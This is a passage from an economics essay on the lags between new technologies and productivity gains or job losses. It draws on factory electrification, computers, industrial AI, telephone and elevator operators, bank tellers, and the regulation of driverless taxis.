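In the 1890s, some owners began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors for some 40 workshops. Managers could stop one department while the others ran. Owners could also build factories that line shafts would have made impractical, such as one in Middletown, Connecticut, with workshops in six separate wings.

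The last step was unit drive, with a motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth between rows. Without shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy parts to any machine, and the rooms were brighter and cleaner. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building.

Very little of the benefit came from cheaper power. Fuel or electricity made up between 0.5 and 3 percent of the cost of most products. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, which lowered total costs by less than 1 percent. Unit drive saved more energy, but it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity and usually cost more to install. The larger gain was in output. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that factories often produced 20 or 30 percent more with the same space,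 machines and workers after switching to electric driving. Owners probably reported their best results, but even half that gain would have been worth far more than the coal savings. Owners who thought of a motor as a cheaper steam engine had little reason to switch quickly.

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the payoff came. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

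| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 percent a year after it, including about 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) uses a broader measure, total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. By that measure, manufacturing productivity grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so a few inventions can't explain the acceleration.

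Motors supplied half of factory power by 1919, after a decade of almost no productivity growth. But that share includes motors that turned old line shafts as well as motors on new machines, and nobody collected separate figures for the three systems. Devine infers from engineers' debates, textbooks and machine designs that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the usual choice only after the First World War.

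### Why factory owners waited

Most owners already had a working factory. David and Wright argue that replacing it didn't pay, even when a new electric factory would have been better, because the old building and its line shafts had cost a great deal and still had years of use left. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept using a motor to turn its shafts until 1962.

Other companies also had to change what they sold. In 1901, toolmakers generally did not design their machines to connect directly to a motor. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models. Factory owners also needed cheap electricity. In 1909, factories generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves. In 1919, they bought the power for 57 percent of their motor capacity from utilities, which had built larger power stations and longer lines. Some utilities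 also helped factories with the redesign. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering for free.

These explanations are about national trends, and several things changed at once. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) instead follows individual factories, using reports that the state of North Carolina published between 1905 and 1926. Its main data cover 714 cotton mills. Five percent of the reporting mills used electricity in 1905 and 83 percent in 1926.

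Damron compared changes at mills that electrified with changes over the same years at mills that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were about 11 percent more productive per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water power were hardly more productive. This comparison is weaker because it doesn't allow for other lasting differences between the mills, but it fits the explanation that motors raised productivity only when owners reorganised their mills around them.

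Gains that large make it puzzling that any mill waited. Mills that ran on water were slower to switch than mills that ran on steam, probably because water power costs almost nothing once the wheel is in place. Smaller mills also waited longer. In other industries, factories were more likely to have electricity if they had more capital or were within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. A mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would switch, so the late adopters don't seem to have been simply the worst-run mills.

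New mills had no old equipment to protect, and all but 19 of the 136 that opened after 1919 used electricity. Three of those 19 had taken over an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. The industry therefore electrified partly as new mills opened, and that process can take as long as old buildings last.

The gains from electrification that Damron measured are too small to explain the whole surge in productivity in the 1920s. Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 72 percent in that decade, while a mill gained about 10 percent from electrifying. Factories in other industries gained about 25 percent, among those Damron could follow from 1915 to 1920, and new factories may have gained more. According to Damron, earlier studies credit electrification with a quarter to a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity. One of them is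 Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which made the electric motor the standard comparison for computers.

David and Wright attribute part of the productivity surge to higher wages. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, kept their workers longer and had more reason to save labour. Without the rise in wages, electrification might have raised productivity more slowly. The surge also needed good economic conditions, since firms build new factories when they expect to sell more.

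Countries that electrified later could do it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its factories had roughly caught up with America's by the end of the 1930s. Japan's factories had switched to electricity even more completely than America's by 1930, and many small weaving shops went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors. David and Wright's explanation is that followers can copy a finished design and skip the pioneers' mistakes. If they are right, some of the American delay was the time people needed to work out how to design an electric factory.

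### The computer paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This remained true for another decade. American output per hour grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972 but by only 0.8 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, when computers were spreading to ordinary desks, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

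Solow's puzzle concerns a delay that comes after firms adopt a technology. Cotton mill owners waited to buy motors, but many offices already had computers when Solow complained. In the bookkeeper's case, the firm would have passed the adoption date and still be getting no more work done per hour.

David sorts economists' explanations for the slow gains from computers into three groups. Some blamed the statistics, which don't capture better service or new products well. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, or had forgotten that computers made up only a small share of the economy's equipment. Daniel Sichel, for example, estimated that hardware and software together could have added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993. David himself thought the gains were real but would take decades, because firms needed new skills, new forms of organisation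 and sometimes new laws before they could use computers well.

Soon after David wrote, growth in American output per hour picked up, averaging close to 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then slowed again in the United States and most other rich countries. The decade of faster growth fits his account, but it also fits the view that computers gave the economy a single, limited boost.

Studies of individual firms are better evidence that reorganisation mattered. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt examined 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as any other investment of the same cost, but over five to seven years they added as much as five times that amount. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the additional output came from changes firms gradually made alongside their investment in computers.

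Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002) that computers raised output more in firms that also gave teams of workers more say over their own work and employed more educated people. In an earlier summary of this research, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that firms which combined computers with decentralised work were about 5 percent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers but kept the old organisation could end up worse off than if they had bought nothing.

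One of their examples is a medical products manufacturer they call MacroMed, which installed computer-controlled machines that could switch quickly between products. Workers had learned on the old machines to stay productive by avoiding changeovers, so they kept making long runs of one product, and the new machines brought little benefit. Productivity improved greatly only when managers put the new equipment in a new plant with hand-picked young employees who had few of the old habits.

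These firms decided for themselves whether to reorganise. Well-managed companies may be quicker to buy computers and change how people work, and they might have grown faster anyway. The MacroMed case doesn't settle this, because its managers chose the workers for the new plant, so some of the improvement may have come from better workers.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse than it is. Suppose the plumbing firm's staff work 20,000 hours a year and bring in $2 million, or $100 an hour. In the first year with its new software, they spend 1,000 of those hours moving records and learning new routines, and income falls to $1.9 million. Measured output falls to $95 an hour. But the staff have also produced clean records and a working routine. If these are worth the $100,000 in lost income, true output is still $100 an hour.

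A few years later, the same hours bring in $2.1 million, and measured output reaches $105 an hour. The statistics now overstate the firm's productivity growth. They include the extra $100,000 but not the records and routines that helped to produce it, so the whole gain appears to have needed no extra inputs.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. National statistics mostly miss intangible assets such as routines, training and data. When a new technology arrives, firms build these assets faster than they use them, so official figures understate productivity growth. Later, as firms use what they have built, the figures overstate it. The J-curve is named for this dip below true growth and later rise above it.

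Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on the same research, reduces the accounting to one line:

g* = (1 − η)g + η(i − k)

Here g* is true productivity growth and g is the measured rate. η is the share of total output that consists of new intangibles, i is the growth rate of investment in intangibles, and k is the growth rate of ordinary capital such as machines. The formula assumes that the existing stock of intangibles grows as fast as ordinary capital.

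In the invented example below, true productivity always grows by 1.5 percent a year and η stays at 5 percent.

| Period | Growth of investment in intangibles (i) | Growth of capital (k) | True productivity growth | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms reorganise | 25% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Investment levels off | 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Firms use what they built | 0% | 10% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

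Measured growth quadruples over the three periods, although the true rate does not change. The error depends on the difference between i and k, so even a very large investment in intangibles causes little error if it grows steadily. Syverson finds this for research and development. The stock market values each dollar that firms spend on it at about two dollars, but spending has grown so steadily for decades that the measurement error is small.

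Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimate the hidden investment from share prices. An earlier study found that each dollar of computer equipment a firm owned was associated with about $12 of market value. The equipment itself accounts for only $1 of that, so the rest must come from other assets, which they interpret as software, skills and redesigned work. After counting these assets, they estimate that the level of American productivity was 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017.

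That number depends heavily on how one interprets share prices. Investors also pay more for a company with little competition, and such companies may buy more computers. The $12 estimate was uncertain by about $4 either way, and Syverson tries much smaller ratios in his talk. He also points out that the theory doesn't explain why growth slowed after 2004, because the slowdown is larger in the corrected figures.

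For AI, the J-curve is still mostly a forecast. In 2022, Syverson thought that firms' hidden investment in AI had been too small to affect national figures before 2020, but might just be getting large enough to do so.

### AI in American factories

The dip in a J-curve could also be a real loss of productivity, as it would be if the plumbing firm sent out wrong invoices for six months and lost customers. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such losses in large US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that began to use AI in production became less productive at first. They had more half-finished goods on the floor, bought more robots and cut staff. The paper concludes that the changeover itself lowered productivity, and that mismeasurement explains only part of the dip.

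The early adopters that survived their early losses later grew faster than other firms on average. That average leaves out firms that failed partly because of AI, so a manager deciding whether to adopt it should expect worse results than the survivors had.

McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that established firms find the change especially difficult, as owners of old factories did with electricity. Her team's *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) reports that larger factories were more likely to use AI in 2021 and that a factory's earlier productivity did not predict its use, another parallel with Damron's cotton mills. Managers most often named cost and the lack of a suitable use as obstacles, followed by a lack of expertise.

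These data all predate ChatGPT. AI in a factory in 2021 usually meant specialised systems, such as cameras that spot faulty parts, and someone had to connect them to the machinery. A chatbot that drafts invoices takes much less work to connect, but a firm that wants software to run its accounts without a bookkeeper has to rebuild more than one step of its bookkeeping.

### S-curves and adoption lags

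When economists plot the share of users of a new technology against time, they often get a flattened S. A few people start, many others follow, and then few are left to join. Zvi Griliches made this curve a tool of economics with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), a study of a higher-yielding seed that American farmers began to plant in the 1930s. He fitted the share of land under the new seed to the formula

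P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))),

where K is the ceiling that the share approaches, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years.

Farmers in Iowa took roughly four years to go from planting 10% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed to planting 90%. Farmers in parts of the South started about a decade later and switched more slowly. Griliches attributed much of this difference to profit. Farmers switched faster where hybrid seed raised their income more, and seed companies went first to the regions where they could sell the most.

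Some farmers started late partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for different climates, and seed bred for Iowa would not do as well in Alabama. A national adoption curve would therefore combine the wait for suitable seed with the wait for farmers to buy it. People could mix up the same two delays when measuring AI adoption if they date AI's arrival from the first occupation it suits and then call every later occupation slow to adopt.

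Electric power in factories fits the same curve fairly well. If the ceiling is 100 percent, the 1909 and 1929 shares give b of about 0.12, so going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 37 years, nine times as long as in Iowa. A farmer could try the new seed in one field with his old tools, but a factory owner might need a new building to try electric power.

The curve is much better at describing how a technology has spread than at predicting how a new one will. In the early years, curves with quite different ceilings fit the data almost equally well, so a technology that will stop at a fifth of firms can look the same as one that will reach them all.

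Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, averaging more than a century for steam and motor ships and about fifteen years for personal computers.

The 45-year figure measures the lag until a country begins to use a technology, not until most of its firms have it, so it does not estimate how long a job takes to change. The trend towards shorter lags is probably real, but the method exaggerates it because the data end in 2003. A technology from the 1970s could not show a fifty-year lag, even if some countries would take that long to begin using it.

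Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a new technology, but falling further behind in how much they use it. Faster arrival therefore doesn't guarantee faster growth in heavy use, which is what changes occupations. AI arrives very fast compared with earlier technologies because it reaches people through computers and phones they already own.

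### Objections to the comparison

Electricity and computers both went through a long disappointment and then a surge, but they are weak evidence that AI will do the same. Two or three famous cases make a small sample, and historians chose them after they knew the outcomes. A technology that never pays off also begins with disappointing figures, so nobody can tell from the first half of a J-curve alone whether a reorganisation is productive or a waste of money. David acknowledges that some investments in a new technology lead to dead ends, and that nothing guarantees a recovery.

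The British and Japanese cases add less evidence than they seem to, because both concern the electric motor in the same decades. It is also unclear which other technologies belong in the sample. David and Wright worry that the list of general-purpose technologies has grown so long that the idea is "getting out of hand". A long list would include technologies that changed production quickly as well as slowly, and the average delay might be very different.

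Technologies can spread quickly when production does not have to be redesigned around them, as hybrid corn did in Iowa. A bookkeeper can start using a chatbot to draft letters today, just as a farmer could try the new seed in one field. But an accounting system that acts alone needs clean records, access to the bank and someone responsible for its mistakes. Electricity is therefore a better comparison for automating whole occupations than for helping people with single tasks.

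David and Wright's point about followers also weakens the argument for a forty-year delay. Pioneers spent much of that time finding out how to build an electric factory, and Japan could copy what they learned. Software firms can copy a good design for an automated office much faster than builders could copy a factory, and can sell it to thousands of customers. Old buildings delayed electrification because they lasted for decades, whereas firms replace most office software far sooner. A firm's habits, or the contracts and records that depend on them, might last as long as a building.

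Productivity and employment don't have to move together, so a slow rise in productivity doesn't mean that workers have decades to adjust. In Devine's figures for manufacturing, total hours of work rose by 74 percent between 1899 and 1919, while productivity grew slowly. Between 1919 and 1929, output rose by 64 percent but hours fell by 5 percent. If demand had grown only a little, the loss of work would have been severe.

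Damron found no significant change in the number of employees when a cotton mill electrified. The highest wages in the mill rose by 3 to 5 percent and the lowest did not change, which fits the idea that motors mainly reduced unskilled work such as moving materials. Old mills may still have lost business to new ones, which a comparison within each mill would not detect.

Job losses can come before productivity gains. The factories that McElheran and colleagues studied cut staff while their productivity was still falling. A firm may dismiss people because it expects the new system to work, or because it needs the money to pay for it. National productivity can also stay flat while a single occupation collapses, because one occupation is a small part of the economy. This happened to telephone operators when exchanges became automatic.

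## How long have single occupations taken to disappear?

Telephone operators are the best-documented example of workers replaced by machines, because AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and kept detailed records. Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in March 1889. AT&T's Bell System companies installed their first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and converted their last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, try to explain why AT&T took almost 90 years to automate one task.

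Telephone operators switched calls. A caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. At busy times, an operator who took requests might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour. By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half of its workforce.

### The thirty years before Bell began

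Strowger's switch went into public service in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, reports that about 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers could dial their own calls by 1910, all customers of small independent companies. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines did not match operators on speed and errors until about 1917. That year, AT&T's engineers recommended them for large cities, where they expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

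The machine wasn't good enough for Bell in 1889. Automation became feasible in large cities in about 1917, and Bell began automating two years later. At least part of the first 28 years was spent waiting for better equipment.

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the rest of the business also had to change before automatic switching could work. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. Names couldn't be dialled, so AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial, and callers dialled the start of the name. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped people who had the wrong number, and AT&T had to find other ways to do these jobs. Subscribers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialling. Preparing one exchange usually took two to three years, although the changeover took a few minutes.

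Feigenbaum and Gross call a task like this an "integral task", meaning one that is part of every other activity in the firm. In their model, each activity combines a task of its own with the integral task. Machines cut the cost of an activity by α/2 for each of the two tasks they do. The activity also costs β less if both tasks are done the same way, either by people or by machines:

cost of an activity = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its tasks that machines do) − β (if both are done the same way)

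Suppose a firm has ten activities, α is 0.2 and β is 0.15.

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Tasks to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0 |
| Call switching only | 0.90 | 1 |
| Call switching and the ten other tasks | 0.65 | 11 |

Automating call switching alone would raise the firm's costs even if the machine were free. It saves 0.10 on each activity but loses 0.15 because the machine doesn't fit the manual work around it. Automating only the integral task is never worthwhile when β is greater than α/2. To gain from automation, the firm has to change everything, which is worthwhile only if it has enough customers to cover the cost of automating eleven tasks.

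Task bundling, which can protect a job when its tasks are hard to separate, doesn't explain this delay well. When AT&T automated call switching, it gave the operators' remaining tasks, such as billing, to other workers. The difficulty came from the operators' connections to the rest of the company.

Nobody has measured β for AT&T, so the model shows only that reorganisation could have caused a delay. Feigenbaum and Gross used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to compare cities before and after they switched to dialling. After the change, the local telephone industry employed about half as many operators and 30 percent fewer people overall, but more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers. The switch clearly came with wide changes in the business. These figures don't show how much of Bell's delay those changes caused, and its early tests also gave it a good technical reason to wait.

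### The sixty years after Bell began

Dial telephones made up 32 percent of the Bell System's telephones in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. The Depression slowed the conversion to dial and wartime limits on copper stopped it, but neither lasted long enough to explain why the conversion continued until 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the remaining delay to the size of local markets. An exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and about 50 million for 10,000. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to the number of possible connections, an exchange with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. By 1940, telephone companies had at least partly converted 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and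 7 percent of the rest. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when its exchange was converted.

This explanation fits Bell better than it fits the independent companies, which served small towns and automated first. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy quoted by Price, points out that automatic switches also cost more per customer as a network grew, which favoured small companies. Small exchanges also had too few calls to pay for an operator at night, which gave them another reason to automate.

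Price also disagrees with Feigenbaum and Gross about why Bell started when it did. Price thinks the most important reason was probably the rise in wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women had jobs did not convert any sooner, which suggests that a shortage of workers wasn't the cause. But they compare cities with one another, so they can't rule out that a national rise in wages persuaded Bell to begin everywhere.

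AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have made it slow. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because the regulators let AT&T charge more when it invested in equipment. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia's changeover ran from 1912 to 1991. Both countries had state-run telephone services, so the American form of ownership can't be the whole explanation. Neither service was a competitive business, though, so these cases don't show how fast competing companies would have moved.

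### What happened to the operators

The number of telephone operators kept rising for about thirty years after Bell began to replace them with machines, because Americans made many more calls. By Price's figures, it rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 in the middle of the century, then fell below 250,000 by 1960 and to 40,000 by 1984. In 1964, a year before Bell installed its first permanent electronic exchange, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline might be nearly over, because she believed no machine in the foreseeable future could handle credit card calls, conference calls and directory enquiries.

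Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) find in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the number of young women working as telephone operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as the city switched to dialling.

They then followed individual operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to trace them. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, both in cities that converted and in cities that did not.

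Ten years later, women who had been operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the rate elsewhere. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have a job. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paying occupation.

These losses might have been larger if operators had stayed longer. AT&T's internal memos describe up to 40 percent of operators leaving each year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent operators two to three years before a conversion would lose 64 to 78 percent of them, about as many as it expected to replace, without dismissing anyone. Older operators were less likely to leave voluntarily, which may be why they suffered most.

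Young women who entered the workforce after a city converted did better. In converted cities, the share of young, white, American-born women with jobs did not measurably fall. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, ended up in slightly lower-paying occupations.

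Employment among this group of young women did not measurably fall, but at the usual 5 percent level the data are also consistent with no other jobs replacing the lost ones. The lost operator jobs had employed 0.66 percent of the group, and the estimated change in the group's employment was 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43. The growth in typing and restaurant work makes it unlikely that no other jobs replaced them. Feigenbaum and Gross also find that losses tended to outweigh new jobs in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, so the recovery depended on other employers wanting to hire.

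### Elevator operators

Elevators without operators date from the 1890s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, but the early ones served private houses and small apartment buildings. The Health Care Blog, citing the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, dates electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950. The 1950 date presumably refers to the modern kind for large buildings.

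Much of the fifty-year delay in adopting automatic elevators was probably a wait for better doors and controls. An elevator that worked in a private house couldn't necessarily manage crowds on thirty floors. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* repeats the popular account that the machine was ready in 1900 and the public was too nervous to ride in it for fifty years. People may well have been nervous, but that probably explains only part of the delay.

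Building owners adopted these quickly once they existed. GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today* reports that most new elevators still needed an operator in 1950 and that almost none did by 1959. In New York, the number of operators fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, or about 9 percent a year, according to a union president quoted in a news report that Realtime1960s reproduces. A building owner could convert elevators independently, whereas a telephone company had to change every subscriber's telephone and directory.

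### Typists

Dedicated word-processing machines reached offices in the 1970s, and personal computers followed in the 1980s. Companies had employed whole rooms of typists, and according to GOBankingRates, these typing pools disappeared because computers and word-processing software became standard. The decline of typists is hard to date because the 1950 census counted them together with stenographers and secretaries.

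Switches took over the work of connecting telephone calls, but people still type in the computer age, mostly their own letters. Bessen describes the same change in publishing. Designers used to draw a page, send it to a typesetter, mark corrections and send it back. Desktop publishing software let them make the corrections themselves, so typesetters lost jobs and graphic designers gained them.

### Bank tellers

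The first cash machine in the United States appeared in 1969, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019). The Bankograph, a deposit machine, was an earlier attempt to automate tellers' work. It spent a short time in the lobby of a New York bank in 1960 and attracted few customers, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The number of cash machines grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to Econlife. Bessen argues that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and needed tellers in each.

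This popular example of automation creating jobs is weaker than it looks. The number of tellers rose by only 5 percent in those 17 years, while total American employment rose by more than a quarter. Bessen also notes that deregulation was partly responsible for the growth in bank employment up to the early 1980s, so cash machines don't account for all of that growth. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010.

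Tellers have lost jobs since then. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the losses to mobile banking, which is plausible. A cash machine did one of the teller's tasks, but customers still came to the bank, where they might ask a teller for something else. A customer who pays bills on a phone may have no reason to visit the branch. Mobile banking could therefore eliminate tellers' jobs without doing everything a teller does. But banks were also under pressure to cut costs after the 2008 financial crisis, so the timing alone doesn't prove that phones were responsible.

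### Where the long interval falls

The table uses the four dates from the bookkeeping example and adds the peak in employment. It uses the date when a machine first worked as a proxy for parity, which is hard to establish so long afterwards. The dates for typists and mobile banking are rough.

| Occupation | Machine first worked | Feasible | Widely used | Employment peaked | Shrunk to a remnant |
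|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators (Bell System) | 1889 | About 1917 for local calls in large cities | 1930s | About 1950 | 1980s |
| Elevator operators | 1890s, in small buildings | About 1950 | 1950s | About 1950 (New York) | Probably the 1970s |
| Typists | 1970s | 1980s, with authors typing for themselves | 1980s and 1990s | Unclear | Probably the 2000s |
| Bank tellers, after cash machines | 1969 | Never, since the machines mainly handled cash | About 2000 | No peak in this period | Did not happen |
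| Bank tellers, after mobile banking | Late 2000s | Not yet for the whole job | 2010s | About 2010 | Not yet |

Building owners waited about fifty years for an automatic elevator that suited large buildings. Once they had one, they replaced most of New York's elevator operators within about fifteen years.

For telephone operators, 59 of the 89 years came after Bell began to automate in 1919. Those 59 years overstate the delay for most people because they run until the last small exchange was converted. Bell had converted more than half of its telephones within 21 years of the first installation in Norfolk, so a typical subscriber's wait after 1919 was shorter than the 30 years Bell had taken to begin. The date of the last conversion shows when a technology ended, but it is a poor guide to when most workers lose their jobs.

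The national number of operators fell gradually, by about 6 percent a year between 1950 and 1984, but a single city could lose most of its young operators almost overnight. An operator in Norfolk, for example, would have seen her job end on a particular day.

These four occupations, like electricity and computers, are famous cases, so they can show that long delays happen, but we can't use them to estimate the typical delay. A fair sample would include occupations that seemed just as vulnerable but survived, as radiologists have so far.

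### What the census count misses

Bessen's count avoids this problem because it starts with all 271 occupations in the 1950 census. He found that automation had eliminated only one of them, elevator operators, by 2010. He individually checked occupations that the census had renamed or merged into larger ones. According to Fox News, citing the news site Quartz, he counted 32 occupations lost to falling demand, such as boardinghouse keepers, and five lost to obsolete technology, such as telegraph operators.

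The number of occupations that have disappeared depends on what counts as disappearing. Telephone operators survived by Bessen's count, since the telecommunications industry still employed 1,460 of them in 2019, according to Price. There were 342,000 operators in the mid-twentieth century, although that figure probably includes people who ran switchboards in hotels and offices. A forecast that machines would eliminate telephone operators would therefore be wrong by Bessen's standard, even though almost all of the jobs disappeared.

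The answer also depends on how finely the census divides work. Typists could disappear without their category disappearing, because it also includes secretaries. In a study of employment trends, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2006) notes that the 1950 census had 269 occupations, and that researchers merged some of them to leave 230 that they could follow over time. Each merger makes it harder to see a small occupation disappear. A list from 1950 also leaves out any occupation that appeared later and disappeared before 2010.

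Automation is also hard to separate from other causes. Bessen doesn't count airline check-in kiosks as automation, because they pass the work to the passenger. But elevator passengers also press their own buttons, and callers dial their own numbers. Bessen attributes the loss of telegraph operators to obsolescence, although new machines ended their jobs too. In the same data, technology of any kind eliminated six occupations, still only about 2 percent of the list.

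These objections don't overturn Bessen's main conclusion that automation between 1950 and 2010 nearly always took over only part of an occupation. He uses this record to criticise a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who worked with machine learning researchers and judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. None had been completely automated by 2016. Bessen infers that either the researchers were wrong about the technology or large obstacles prevented its use.

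Three years is too short to tell whether a technology can replace most workers in an occupation. In 1917, AT&T's engineers recommended automatic switching for large cities, and they were right that it could replace most local operators. Three years later, operators were still connecting nearly all of the Bell System's calls.

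## How much delay comes from law, liability and public acceptance?

The law can keep a working machine out of use. The driverless taxi company Waymo sells more than 500,000 rides a week, but none in New York City. New York still requires a person behind the wheel, and Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, calls the reason for Waymo's absence political, not technical.

A rule causes delay only if firms would otherwise already be using the machine. Let T be the year when the machine works well enough, E the year when it becomes cheaper than a worker, and L the year when the law allows it. Firms can start in the latest of these years, so the delay caused by the law is

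L − max(T, E), or zero if this is negative.

If a machine can do the job in 2024 (T), is cheap enough to use in 2027 (E) and is legal in 2030 (L), the law causes three years of delay. If the machine isn't cheap enough until 2032, repealing the rule would not speed up its adoption. This is a simplification, because a strict rule can also push back T and E. Companies spend less on machines for markets they can't enter.

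### How people stay in the job

An occupational licence is a government credential that a person needs to do a particular job. Licences normally belong to people, so a machine can't hold one however good it becomes, but it can still do most of the work under a licensed person's name.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, can delay automation by making it worthwhile to pay people to check the software's work. Suppose the plumbing firm's software gets one tax return in 200 wrong, and each mistake costs the firm $5,000. The expected loss is $25 per return, so the firm won't pay a person $60 to check each one. If its insurer refuses to cover unchecked returns and a mistake costs the firm $20,000, the expected loss is $100 and the check is worth paying for. If the software improves to one wrong return in 400, the loss falls to $50 and the firm can drop the check. Better software can therefore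 remove a liability barrier, but it doesn't remove a licensing rule.

Lawmakers can also decide who is liable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a national system of authorisation and liability for driverless passenger services (*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, 2026). The act makes a company responsible for how its authorised system drives.

Regulators may also have to approve the machine itself, and approval takes as long as the testing and paperwork do. Workers can strike for a contract that limits the use of machines, but they have to win those limits again when the contract ends. Some customers will pay more to have a person do the work even if no rule requires it.

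### Driverless taxis

California requires two approvals. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars can drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company can carry paying passengers in them. The table shows how long the commission took, using the dates in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| Where Waymo wanted to carry passengers | Filed | Approved | Days |
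|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 2022 | August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 2025 | May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, with a new vehicle | January 2026 | August 2026 | 198 |

These reviews add up to less than a year and a half, and Waymo kept running its existing services during the last three. The table leaves out the DMV's own reviews. Some of the waiting was also Waymo's choice, since it filed its latest request 68 days after the DMV approved the expansion. Waymo (2026) opened its San Diego service to everyone in October, two months after the commission's approval.

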